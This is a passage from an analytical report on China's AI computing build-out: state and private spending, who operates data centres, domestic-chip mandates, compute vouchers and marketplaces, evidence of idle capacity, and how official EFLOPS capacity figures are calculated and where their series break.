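Only part of this money buys AI computing in China. Tencent's total also includes land, office campuses and intellectual property, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026). Tencent described its prepayments in the second and third quarters as abnormally high, so some of the equipment may arrive later. Higher prices account for part of Alibaba's increase. The company gave rising chip-component costs as one reason for its spending, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026).

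The private companies' spending suggests that the state is not the main buyer of AI computing. The carriers' 80.8 billion yuan is about a fifth of the 400 billion that the national plan would require each year. If the plan goes ahead at that size, either most of the money will have to come from government debt, state funds and banks, or the carriers will have to spend several times as much as they do now.

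Private firms may not keep up this pace either. Tencent expects its cash spending to stay near its peak through 2027 and then decline, according to Yicai's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Alibaba's free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion yuan in the September quarter. Its chief executive, Wu Yongming, expects spending to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and cash flow to turn positive after that. Wu has also said that investment in AI computing should pay for itself within three years. The state can wait longer for a return on a programme it finances with bonds of more than ten years.

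### Who runs the centres

One of Bloomberg's sources said that state carriers such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the data centres in the new national network and keep them connected. The carriers already own the long-distance lines and have decades of experience housing other companies' servers.

China Daily reports that China Mobile's AI data centres have a contracted scale of more than 7 gigawatts. That is about 40 times the estimated computing load of Huawei's Hohhot campus. But contracted capacity may include unfinished buildings or empty halls, so the figure is a better guide to China Mobile's plans than to the machines it has running. China Telecom has built 16 parks in the 100-megawatt class and calls itself the country's largest provider of AI data centre services, according to China Daily's *AI-powered computing, connectivity in focus* (2026).

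The three carriers' reported AI computing capacity is only about a seventh of the national total. In March 2026 China Mobile reported 92.5 EFLOPS, China Telecom 91 and China Unicom 45, a combined 228.5 EFLOPS. The official national count for the end of 2025 was 1,590 EFLOPS. China Mobile's and China Telecom's figures include leased capacity or capacity that others built. The comparison is rough, since the totals may use different numerical precisions.

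The share is low partly because a carrier often provides only the building, power, cooling and network connection, while the customer brings its own servers. China Mobile, for example, earned 19 billion yuan from data centres in the first half of 2026 but only 5.3 billion from AI computing services, according to 张, in *中国移动上半年营运收入同比下降1.1%，算力业务成增长引擎，AIDC收入大增486%*. Revenue from AI computing services is growing much faster, at 130% a year. Revenue from AI data centres rose by 486%.

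City and provincial governments take part mainly through companies that they own. Strider and SCSP's *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) identifies 207 AI data centres, roughly half of them operating and the rest announced. Strider is a private intelligence firm, and SCSP is a US organisation that promotes American competitiveness. They found 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers behind the centres:

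- 228 companies, both state-owned and private
- 77 government bodies, mostly local governments and agencies that run high-tech zones
- 13 universities and research institutes

Nearly a quarter of the participants are government bodies, not counting state-owned companies. The list probably understates the private sector, because Strider and SCSP searched for sites that Chinese sources describe as "intelligent computing centres" or "supercomputing centres". A cloud company's ordinary data centre may hold thousands of AI chips without being called either.

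More than 30 cities are developing AI computing centres, according to Tao, and *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that some major cities are losing new investment to towns and counties. This competition lets builders choose among sites and subsidies, but it has also raised concerns about overbuilding.

Private landlords such as GDS and VNET build data centres and lease space in them, much as the carriers do. A large state programme could take business from them or bring them more, and investors evidently expected it to bring more. On the day of the Bloomberg report, GDS shares rose by as much as 12% in early US trading and VNET's by 17%, even though the report named the carriers as the main operators.

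Huawei sells chips and complete systems to other operators, and it owns the chips at its own campus in Hohhot. ZTE has long depended on the carriers' phone networks for sales but is moving into AI servers and the chips that connect them. Alibaba designs chips, runs a cloud business and develops models, so it can supply state data centres while competing with the carriers.

### A city centre in Chengdu

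The Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center shows how these roles can combine and be hard to separate. It opened in 2022 in an industrial park in Pidu, a district of Chengdu in south-western China. Strider and SCSP put the total investment at about $1.5 billion.

Urban land in China belongs to the state, so the state almost certainly owns the site in Pidu. Local governments grant companies the right to use such land, for up to 50 years if it is industrial. Strider and SCSP do not name the company that holds this right in Pidu.

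Three companies established the centre: Zhisuan Yunteng (Chengdu) Technology and Chengdu Zhisuan Cloud Big Data, which are state-owned, and Huawei, which is legally private. Strider and SCSP don't say how much each company invested or name a separate construction contractor. The centre would be a largely public project with a private technology partner if the state companies supplied most of the capital, but not if Huawei did.

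The two state-owned companies are the most likely operators. Their names include "Zhisuan", the Chinese term for intelligent computing, which suggests that the city set them up for this business. Huawei may run some of the technical systems.

**Chip supplier.** Strider and SCSP list Chinese-made x86 processors and accelerators called deep-learning computing units (DCUs), both of which the Chinese chip company Hygon makes. Huawei would be the obvious candidate, but its Ascend accelerators use a different design. The site may contain equipment from both companies, or the description may belong partly to another facility. Chengdu also has a national supercomputing centre, and the listed software includes programs for fluid dynamics and electromagnetics, which are typical of scientific supercomputing.

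An anchor tenant is a large customer that commits to a data centre early and makes its income more predictable. The Chengdu centre is a general-purpose facility, and Strider and SCSP do not name an anchor tenant for it. A centre without one depends on many smaller users, or on the city to cover its losses.

The software list also shows the limits of a policy focused on chips. As of 2023, the centre used 49 applications from foreign developers, 22 of them American, and only 11 from Chinese developers.

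An underwater data centre off Hainan, a southern island province, has a clearer set of partners: a transport investment company wholly owned by the provincial government; Highlander, a marine technology company; and Sinnet, which provides data centre and cloud services. The facility lies 30 metres below the surface, where seawater helps cool the machines, and has a capacity of 2 EFLOPS. In 2024 Sinnet bought 90% of a Highlander subsidiary in Hainan and announced a cloud base in the same county. The provincial company brought state capital and local backing, while its partners brought most of the technical experience.

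### Domestic chips in state-funded centres

The government first encouraged data centres to use Chinese chips and later began to require it. Provinces offered cheaper electricity to large sites that used Chinese chips. Then, in 2025, new guidelines required any data centre with government support to use only domestic chips, according to Tao. Some projects already under way had to replace their foreign chips. Officials also press private companies to buy Chinese chips, but the rule for state-supported sites is more direct because the government can withhold its money.

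The rule's scope depends on what counts as government support. If only grants and government investment count, a carrier could still buy foreign chips with its own profits. If cheap land or power also counts, the rule would cover nearly all large data centres, which could include some that are private in almost every other respect.

The plan that Bloomberg reported in 2026 would rely on Chinese suppliers for at least 80% of technology such as AI chips. That seems odd next to a complete ban on foreign chips, since the state would provide most of the money. Perhaps the 80% applies to a wider range of equipment, such as memory and network hardware, or allows foreign chips in older centres that join the network. Officials may also expect to exceed that minimum.

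Domestic chips also need official approval for sensitive uses. In May 2026 nine types of Chinese AI chip, including some from Huawei, Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads, passed a review by a state technology-security agency, so they can be used more widely in sectors with stricter security requirements. Passing the review doesn't mean a chip is fast, easy to program or available in large numbers.

The rule gives Chinese chip makers a guaranteed market, which can help them pay for better designs and software. But it also forces data centres to work with less mature products from many makers. China Unicom says its scheduling platform supports 30 domestic chips, which is an engineering achievement but also shows how fragmented the supply is.

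### The shortage of chips

More money will not help much if there are too few chips to buy. At the estimated $6.4 billion cost of Huawei's Hohhot campus, 2 trillion yuan would pay for about 46 such campuses, with computing power equivalent to 3.7 million H100s. That is about eight times Huawei's estimated 2025 output of the 910C, its leading AI chip that year. Supplying the campuses over five years would require average annual production of about 1.6 times the 2025 level for this programme alone. Newer chips and other manufacturers make that more achievable, but private companies want the same chips.

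The US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers, but shipments had not begun by June 2026. Bloomberg saw the delay as a sign of the Chinese government's growing confidence in local hardware. The delay hardly affects state-supported centres, since the domestic-chip rule would exclude the H200 anyway.

Chinese companies have also rented advanced chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this by requiring suppliers to have a licence to provide advanced chips for data centres that offer "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also extends licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with some exceptions for US companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A further provision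 makes it harder for chip designers without US approval to have advanced chips made at outside factories.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the restrictions left all Chinese companies with less advanced computing power, whether they rent it abroad or build their own. He expected the next version of Tencent's model to take longer as a result. But he considered the domestic supply sufficient for running finished models, and another Tencent executive said that Chinese chips were processing far more than the company had thought possible a year earlier. This suggests that state-funded centres with domestic chips will be able to run existing models for users more easily than they can train new frontier models.

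Alibaba was more cautious. Wu said changes in computing policy around the world might lead the company to lower its long-term targets for computing capacity and its overall investment. Alibaba is also counting on chips from its own design unit, T-Head, and expects their supply to grow through 2027 and 2028.

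## How computing time reaches users, and why capacity has stood idle

A data centre's chips are useful only if customers can afford to rent them and run their programs on them. Companies and laboratories get public compute through direct allocation, rental, vouchers or online marketplaces.

### Allocation and rental

A government can assign capacity to users it wants to support. In Shenzhen, for example, a city platform supplies computing for an AI system at the intermediate people's court, according to CAICT. The system extracts information from 48 common types of court document. A similar platform in Shanghai serves schools, universities and research institutes. CAICT doesn't give the terms, so some of these users may be paying.

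Most AI companies rent their computing. CAICT describes cloud services as their main source, whether the cloud belongs to a carrier, a city or a private company. Data-centre landlords charge for racks and bandwidth, while cloud companies charge by type of machine and length of use. Newer services charge by the card-hour (one AI chip for one hour), by the finished job, or by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Hubei's provincial platform sells computing in several of these ways and lets customers choose whether its scheduler prioritises low cost, speed, security or renewable power.

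CAICT estimates that China's market for intelligent computing services exceeded 130 billion yuan in 2025. About 50 billion of that came from consumer services such as cloud PCs, which let people run a desktop computer remotely. More than a third of the market therefore probably has little to do with developing AI.

### How a voucher works in Shenzhen

Shenzhen's "training vouchers" cover part of the cost when a company, university or research institute rents AI computing. The Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *深圳市科技创新局2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南* (2025) requires applicants to spend at least 500,000 yuan a year on computing for large models. The voucher covers up to 50% of the contract, or 60% for a company less than a year old, and no applicant can receive more than 10 million yuan a year.

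These invented contracts show the largest voucher that each applicant could get:

| Annual contract (yuan) | Applicant | Largest voucher (yuan) | Applicant pays (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Any | None | 400,000 |
| 2 million | Company under a year old | 1.2 million | 0.8 million |
| 12 million | Older company | 6 million | 6 million |
| 30 million | Older company | 10 million | 20 million |

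The applicant signs a contract with an approved provider and asks the bureau for a voucher. It then uses the voucher as part of its payment, and the provider claims the money from the bureau after delivering the service. Under the bureau's 2026 redemption rules, the amount the provider can claim depends on the final bill. If the company with the 12 million yuan contract used only 10 million yuan of computing, the provider could claim at most 5 million yuan.

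The 2026 voucher rules cover inference only when it tests the results of a stage of training, so a company can't use the vouchers to run a finished chatbot for the public. To join the scheme, a provider needs a system that logs usage and at least 300 PFLOPS of capacity at 16-bit precision, or roughly 300 H100s, according to *深圳市科技创新局2025年度第二批深圳市训力券“服务机构入库”项目申请指南* (2025). A modest city computing centre could meet that capacity requirement.

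Other schemes suit larger customers. Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the capital, refunds up to 30% of a company's GPU rent, capped at 20 million yuan a year. A company would have to spend about 67 million yuan a year on rent to reach that cap, and five such companies would use up the zone's annual budget of 100 million yuan. One track of Beijing's city-level scheme requires a contract of at least 20 million yuan. Shanghai offers 1 billion yuan of computing vouchers a year, according to GMT8 Press's *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026).

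All four schemes require the customer and the provider to be unaffiliated, presumably to prevent sham contracts. Alibaba therefore can't claim a subsidy for using its own cloud. Beijing's city rules exclude even small direct or indirect shareholdings, so a start-up with Alibaba as an investor couldn't use a voucher at Alibaba Cloud either.

Vouchers may also pay for time on foreign chips. Shanghai's 2026 application forms include sample entries for Nvidia's A100 and H100 alongside Huawei's Ascend 910B. State-supported data centres must buy domestic chips, but a company with a Shanghai voucher can apparently rent Nvidia chips from other providers.

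Cities have also begun to subsidise the use of finished models. E-Town's "model vouchers" cover up to 50% of the cost, excluding hardware, with a limit of 5 million yuan. Shanghai has a similar voucher for companies that pay for another developer's model by the token.

### Computing supermarkets, computing banks and the national platform

A "computing supermarket" is an online marketplace where customers compare and buy capacity from many providers. In a "computing bank", owners deposit spare capacity, and the bank schedules it for other customers at quieter times. Huanqiu's *上海提出对企业开展AI研发应用,给予“算力券”“模型券”等支持* (2026) quotes both descriptions from the brokerage GF Securities. In Beijing, a company called NCMatch opened a walk-in "computing power service hall" for small and medium-sized customers, according to the Shijingshan District government's *Buying Computing Power Like Shopping in a Supermarket*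 (2026).

The government is building nationwide marketplaces for computing capacity. Under its plan for national, regional and industry nodes, customers can find registered capacity, buy it and submit jobs through a service centre. By September 2026, according to Xinhua, the national computing service platform had more than 10,000 enterprise users and 200 providers, and offered over 2,000 computing products and 300 large models.

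A year earlier the China Computing Platform, which CAICT helps run, had just over 1,000 registered companies and 100 providers, Huanqiu reported. If Xinhua's figures are for the same platform, the number of users grew about tenfold while the number of providers doubled.

User numbers don't show how much computing the platform sells, and Xinhua doesn't report hours sold, revenue or the largest buyers. A company might register to compare prices and then rent directly from a cloud provider, or buy a few hours once and never return. The figures also don't show whether the platform is finding customers for idle centres or processing sales that would have happened anyway.

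Capacity figures suggest that this market is still small. CAICT reported in April 2026 that the national "computing internet" platform had brought together more than 100 EFLOPS. The official national total at the end of March was 1,880 EFLOPS, according to CGTN (2026). If the platform's total is only slightly above 100 EFLOPS, it covers about 5% of the country's capacity.

In a Sichuan pilot, China Mobile connected 540 PFLOPS to the provincial platform and listed more than 20 configurations. CAICT reports that just over ten customers ordered online, a rare count of actual buyers.

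### What utilisation measures

"Utilisation" can mean the share of racks that hold equipment, the share of chip-hours that customers rent, or the share of peak speed that the chips reach while working. A centre can do well on one measure and badly on another.

Take an invented data centre with room for 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 1 PFLOPS. Its nominal capacity is 10 EFLOPS.

| Step | Share | Equivalent number of chips at full speed |
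|---|---|---|
| Nominal capacity | | 10,000 |
| Racks filled | 60% | 6,000 |
| Hours rented on the installed chips | 50% | 3,000 |
| Peak speed reached during those hours | 40% | 1,200 |

The centre therefore delivers 60% × 50% × 40% = 12% of its nominal capacity, or 1.2 EFLOPS. If its operator counted only the installed chips as capacity, the figure would be 20%. An official could also truthfully report 60%.

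The three shares also call for different remedies: equipment for empty racks, customers for unrented chips, and better software for chips running below peak speed. Software will not bring the last share close to 100%, however. Even well-run training jobs often reach only about 40% of peak speed, because chips wait for data and for one another.

Some rented time also goes unused. Shanghai's voucher form includes a sample applicant that rents 128 chips for 90 days, or 11,520 chip-days. Its logs show jobs running for 10,190 of them, about 88%. The city requires such logs from companies that apply for a voucher themselves, and it can check them against the claim. It could therefore collect much better data on use than a count of filled racks.

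### The evidence of a glut

In April 2024 Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Centre, a Chinese government research body, warned that many places were building data centres to suit suppliers' sales plans rather than demand, according to Che's *China sees glut of AI data centres*. By June 2024, more than 250 data centres were complete or under construction. Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, said some government-backed centres were idle because they were too small or too far from the largest cities.

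Chinese news outlets reported that up to 80% of new computing capacity was unused, according to an MIT Technology Review investigation summarised in AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* repeats the figure from the same investigation, so the two articles count as one source for it. The TechRadar article adds that developers had announced over 500 projects and completed at least 150 by the end of 2024. The investigation also drew on contractors, project managers and an executive at a GPU server company, so the existence of empty centres is better supported than the exact share.

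In July 2025 four sources told Reuters that utilisation was around 20 to 30%, as carried by Malay Mail (2025). That roughly agrees with the earlier figure, but Reuters didn't specify what kind of utilisation the sources meant. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* gives the same range for some western centres and contrasts it with the government's 60% target. The 2021 data-centre plan set that target for racks, so the comparison may be between the share of chips rented and the share of racks filled.

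Reuters also found in procurement documents that state investment in computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, and reached 12.4 billion in the first part of 2025. Governments or developers cancelled 11 projects in 2023 and more than 100 over the following 18 months. The annual number of cancellations rose about sixfold while annual investment rose about tenfold, so the proportion of projects cancelled may not have risen.

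Che cites an even lower usage rate, below 5%, but it is poor evidence about AI centres. It comes from a State Information Centre report on cloud computing and refers to the general-purpose processors in servers that organisations own privately.

Together, these sources are strong evidence that many centres, especially small or remote ones, had few customers in 2024 and early 2025, but they don't establish a reliable national rate.

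### Why the centres stood idle

Local officials had good reasons to build even without customers. A data centre brings in investment immediately, while weak demand shows later, perhaps after the official has moved on. Harbin, Changchun and Nanchang planned AI computing centres costing 450 to 480 million yuan each, and Qingdao planned one for 1.77 billion, according to a 2024 Caijing magazine article translated by Geopolitechs. Officials told the magazine they hoped to attract companies and skilled workers. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that builders expected the government and state-owned firms to become customers.

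Distance was part of the problem. Many western centres exceeded the government's 20-millisecond limit on delay, the same project manager said. Such delays can put off customers who run inference for users on the east coast, though they hardly matter for training. Western centres also struggled to find skilled staff, according to The Strategist, and some lacked enough fibre to move large amounts of data.

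A large training job needs thousands of compatible chips in one place. Fifty centres with 200 chips each can't easily do the work of one centre with 10,000, especially if the chips come from different makers. Officials had quietly told many government-backed centres to favour Chinese hardware of various brands, and experts told Che that this made the problem worse.

Software made this worse. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime told Che that domestic GPUs worked only with certain models, so a company that wanted to train or run a foreign model needed Nvidia chips. Caijing described Huawei's Ascend chips as functional but neither easy to use nor cost-effective. Huawei sent engineers to customers' offices to fix compatibility problems. These accounts date from 2024, and Chinese software has improved since, but they help explain why centres could be idle while developers were looking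 for chips.

Some of the best chips went to owners with little experience in running a cluster or finding customers for it. After the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023, smuggled Nvidia chips often sold in China for four to five times the official price. Large technology companies mostly stayed away for fear of US sanctions. Speculators bought the chips instead, including struggling manufacturers of monosodium glutamate, dyes and textiles that had never worked in computing. Buyers who had paid these prices needed to charge high rents to recover their money.

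Accounting rules and security concerns also split up demand. Caijing found that state bodies and large enterprises preferred private clouds, partly because the equipment counts as an asset on their books, while rent for a public cloud counts as an expense. Many organisations therefore bought servers that they used lightly, and cloud companies lost customers who could have shared machines.

Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* also attributes the idle capacity to DeepSeek, whose efficient models led many companies to adapt existing models instead of training their own. Of 144 companies that registered large models in 2024, only about 10% were still investing in large-scale training, according to the Economic Observer, a Chinese newspaper. This shift probably reduced demand for training in 2025. But it can't explain the warnings of early 2024, and cheap, capable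 models also encouraged more people to use AI.

### Corrections and the growth in use

The central government first tried to limit where data centres could go. At the end of 2023, the NDRC and other agencies told local governments not to build large ones outside the hubs and clusters, but state spending rose tenfold the following year.

The NDRC took stronger measures in 2025. It began a nationwide assessment, tightened its scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small projects. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the NDRC also wanted new projects to have a contract with a buyer and meet a minimum utilisation rate. The contract is probably the better test because it requires someone outside the local government to commit money, although a friendly state-owned company could still sign one.

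Xi Jinping also criticised the rush, asking at a high-level party meeting whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles.

The government's main response to idle capacity at existing centres was to pool it and sell it. MIIT worked with the three state carriers on a network for selling surplus computing, and government advisers described plans for a national, state-run cloud. *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) reports that ten provincial-level regions connected their platforms to the national one in August 2025. MIIT also offered support to companies that could solve some of the technical problems. Its *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025) set goals for 2026 that included raising chip utilisation by at least 50% during inference on large mixed clusters and managing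 at least five separate computing centres as one system.

Pooling makes spare chips easier to find, but it can't make a small cluster suitable for a job that needs a large one. Some customers may also not need it. Fang Lei, of the computing provider Jiuzhang, told China Securities Journal in 2026 that users would build their own systems for dividing work among cloud companies, because they care most about cost. He said fast private networks already let a model developer combine capacity from two providers. The annual rent for such a connection, once sometimes more than a million yuan, had fallen to between 200,000 and 300,000.

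Meanwhile, daily use of AI tokens in China rose from just over 1 trillion at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end of the year and 140 trillion by March 2026, according to figures from Liu Liehong, the head of the NDA, on the Fujian provincial government's website.

This growth didn't necessarily fill the idle centres. ByteDance's Doubao models handled more than 120 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to figures that CAICT cites. If the national total was counted the same way, ByteDance accounted for about 86% of it. The start-up Zhipu reported 4.2 trillion a day through its programming interface, and the three carriers published no comparable figures. Most of the measured growth therefore took place on one private company's service, though ByteDance may rent some of the machines that run it.

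A rough calculation shows how much computing 140 trillion tokens might need. DeepSeek's V3 model uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, and each parameter requires about two operations. If that were typical, the country's daily tokens would require:

140 trillion × 74 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 120 EFLOPS

That is about 6% of the official capacity in March 2026. Chips run well below peak speed during inference, so if they ran at 20% of peak, the same work would occupy about 600 EFLOPS, a third of the total. Smaller models would need less computing power, and long documents would need more. The estimate excludes training and much image and video generation. Even so, a 140-fold increase in tokens doesn't prove that the country's chips are busy.

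### Idle chips during a shortage

China has had idle computing sites and a chip shortage at the same time. When CAICT launched its interconnection platform in July 2024, an analysis on the financial site cnfin.com attributed the simultaneous shortage and waste of computing power to poor matching between buyers and sellers and to regional differences in resources and demand.

Tencent is among the companies that have been short of computing power. Its capital spending rose by only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, and its president, Martin Lau, said the company had long wanted to buy GPUs but couldn't. In June 2026 Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, said the company had never quite had enough computing power. Tencent could have rented idle chips in a remote city's computing centre, but they would have been of little use for training its next model if they were slow, too few or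 incompatible with its software.

The mismatch may shrink as inference takes a larger share of computing, because many separate requests can run on smaller clusters. But a centre with poor connections or outdated chips may still cost more to run than customers will pay.

Idle capacity was still a problem in mid-2026. An article on the National Bureau of Statistics website listed utilisation and scheduling across regions among the areas where Hohhot, one of the most successful hubs, still needed to improve. CAICT's April report likewise described scattered supply as hard to match with demand. Large new centres with good chips are probably in heavy use, but many of the small ones from 2023 and 2024 may never have enough customers.

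### Who uses public centres

The leading developers mostly rely on private computing. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all run their own clouds, although they also rent from others. CAICT credits "intelligent computing centres" with speeding up the training of Baidu's Ernie and Huawei's Pangu models, but both companies operate such centres themselves. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which built its own clusters.

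CAICT names some users of public platforms, and they are smaller or have more specialised needs. Besides the Shenzhen court, they include Singularity Lab, a start-up incubated at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. It used Shenzhen's platform to train a large model on machines in Guizhou, the kind of long-distance job that East Data, West Computing was meant to make possible.

Some public centres are big enough for leading developers. The Beijing AI Public Computing Platform passed 10 EFLOPS in a single cluster in March 2025, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025). That equals about 5,000 to 10,000 Nvidia H100s, depending on the numerical precision behind the figure. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The city says its cluster can support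 models with a trillion parameters, but this doesn't show that any leading developer has trained one there.

Companies can spend vouchers at private clouds, which makes the list of users longer and harder to compile. Beijing E-Town posts the names of successful applicants before it pays them, so such local notices may show more about who benefits than the national platform's user count does.

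## How official capacity figures are made and what they count

Chinese agencies announce the country's AI computing capacity several times a year, far more often than they report how much of it anyone uses. MIIT reports capacity in EFLOPS and the NDA usually uses PFLOPS. All figures in this table are in EFLOPS.

| Date | Intelligent computing capacity (EFLOPS) | Body | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
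| End of 2024 | 90 | MIIT | Not stated |
| First quarter of 2025 | 748 | MIIT | Not stated |
| June 2025 | 788 | MIIT | FP16 |
| August 2025 | 780 | NDA | Not stated |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | NDA, MIIT | FP16 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT | Not stated |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT | FP16 |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | NDA | FP16 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | MIIT | Not stated |

Reports of the same capacity figure often differ in whether they state its precision. Huanqiu gave the June 2025 figure without one, but CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) labels the same number FP16. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) omits the label from the end-2025 figure, while Huanqiu's report on the same NDA document includes it. An article on the National Bureau of Statistics website labels the June 2026 figure FP16, and *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026) reports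 an NDA statement that does the same for July.

MIIT's figures since June 2025 seem to use the same numerical precision. The ministry reported growth of 177% in the year to June 2026, which matches the rise from 788 to 2,185 EFLOPS. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives no precision for its March 2026 figure, but that figure fits between the earlier and later ones that do.

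### The jump from 90 to 748

At the end of 2024, China had 280 EFLOPS of computing power, including 90 EFLOPS for AI, according to Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) figures in China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025). Three months later, the ministry put AI capacity alone at 748 EFLOPS.

China can't have built the reported increase of 658 EFLOPS in one quarter. That increase equals about 665,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, well above Huawei's entire 2025 output of 910C chips, which was equivalent to an estimated 460,000 H100s. Reported capacity grew by only 5% in the following quarter.

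The most likely cause is a switch from FP32 to FP16. Hanso gives the government's older targets in 32-bit terms, and the newer figures are in 16-bit. Halving the number of bits might seem to double a chip's speed, but AI chips have special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers at low precision, so the difference is often much larger. Nvidia's published ratings show how much the result depends on the chip:

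| Basis for converting FP32 to FP16 | Factor | 90 EFLOPS becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple doubling | 2 | 180 |
| Nvidia H20, a weaker chip designed for China | 3.4 | About 300 |
| **Factor needed to reach 748** | **8.3** | **748** |
| Nvidia H100 | 14.8 | About 1,330 |
| Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor | 16 | 1,440 |

The right mix of chips could therefore explain the whole jump, but this is a weak test because the possible factors vary so widely that they would fit almost any new figure.

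Better evidence comes from the market research company International Data Corporation (IDC), which put China's AI capacity at 725.3 EFLOPS in 2024 (谷, 2025), when MIIT's count was still 90. Most of the 748 EFLOPS evidently existed already. But the match with IDC could also mean that MIIT began to count equipment it had previously left out. It may have done both.

### A share that doesn't fit its total

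People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025) gives the 748 EFLOPS as 35% of the country's total computing power. That would make the total about 2,140 EFLOPS:

748 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 2,137

The official total had been 280 EFLOPS a few months earlier, so AI capacity alone was now 2.7 times the old total. Converting the total to FP16 as well doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because computing for other purposes would have had to rise from 190 EFLOPS to about 1,390, and ordinary server processors gain much less from lower precision than AI chips do.

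The 35% probably belongs to the old series, and someone seems to have attached it to the new number. The government's target for 2025 was 35%, and 35% of 280 EFLOPS is 98, a believable increase from 90.

The same article's figures for the eight hubs have a similar problem. It cites NDA figures that put the hubs at 215.5 EFLOPS in early 2025, of which 80.8%, or about 174 EFLOPS, was for AI. A year later the hubs held more than 80% of the national total, or at least 1,500 EFLOPS. The hubs would therefore have gained over 1,300 EFLOPS while the whole country gained 1,134.

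The first hub figure may have covered only the designated clusters, while the later one may have covered whole regions. CAICT's 2025 report puts Shanghai at 100 EFLOPS in July 2025 and Beijing at more than 33. Qingyang had over 50. All three cities are in hub regions, and their combined capacity exceeds 174 EFLOPS.

### A possible second break in late 2025

MIIT reported that China's intelligent computing capacity grew 146% in the year to September 2026, to 2,592 EFLOPS, according to 周 and 赵 (2026) in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*. That implies capacity was about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025 and grew by about 536 EFLOPS in the last quarter of that year. It grew by 292, 303 and 407 EFLOPS in the next three quarters.

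The number of data-centre racks in use also rose sharply, from 10.43 million in early 2025 to 10.85 million in June and 13.73 million by December. Companies may have installed a large stock of chips that winter, or the agencies may have added facilities to the count. The rack figures are only weak evidence, because the June figure comes from MIIT and the December figure from the NDA. If the agencies did widen the count, annual growth rates of 146% and 177% overstate how much China built.

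The official series for total computing power also has a break. In November 2026 the NDA put the total at 3.1 million PFLOPS, or 3,100 EFLOPS, according to China National Radio's *算力总规模位居世界第二* (2026). This is about 11 times the 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. The announcement didn't specify the numerical precision, so comparing the two totals can't show how fast the country's computing power grew.

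### How CAICT calculates computing power

CAICT has published the most detailed method. Its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022), in CSET's translation, contains two separate counts for 2021. One gives 202 EFLOPS for computing devices. The other uses MIIT data and gives 140 EFLOPS for data centres and AI computing centres, which CAICT calls infrastructure.

The device count starts with sales. CAICT takes the number of servers shipped in China each year from IDC and Gartner, another market research company. It separates general-purpose servers from AI servers. It then multiplies each year's shipments by the average speed of a server that year, and adds up the last six years:

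capacity = sum over the last six years of (servers shipped × average speed of that year's servers)

CAICT does this for each type of server, converts the AI results to FP32 and adds supercomputers from published rankings and manufacturers' data. For 2021 the results were:

| Type | Servers shipped in six years | Capacity in 2021 (EFLOPS, FP32) |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 19.6 million | 95 |
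| AI | More than 500,000 | 104 |
| Supercomputers | Counted individually | 3 |

The assigned speed is the hardest part to check, because the white paper doesn't list the averages or explain the conversion to FP32. Dividing 104 EFLOPS by 500,000 servers gives about 208 trillion operations per second per server. But a server with eight A100s, among the best AI chips available in 2021, has an ordinary FP32 rating of 156 trillion, and the average server over the six years is very unlikely to have been faster. CAICT probably started from higher low-precision ratings and scaled them down, which would also affect any later switch to FP16.

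Using this method, CAICT estimated that China had 45% of the world's AI computing power in 2021 and the United States had 28%. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and other analysts have since put the US share at roughly 50 to 75%. These estimates are for different years and may define AI computing differently, but the contrast is a reason to be careful with CAICT's international comparisons.

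CAICT kept the six-year formula and FP32 in its *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2024), which estimates the world's computing devices at 1,397 EFLOPS in 2023.

### Which machines the totals include

MIIT's older figures almost certainly came from the count of data centres, since its 90 EFLOPS for AI at the end of 2024 was less than CAICT's device count had been in 2021. The basis of the newer figures is less clear because the agencies haven't published a comparable formula for them.

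The difference between the two methods matters for several kinds of equipment:

| Equipment | CAICT's device count | Count of data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Retired | Drops out after six years, even if still running; stays in for six years, even if scrapped | Should drop out when removed, but no published rule |
| Idle | Counts in full | No published deduction |
| Privately owned | Included | Included if it is in a data centre that officials count |
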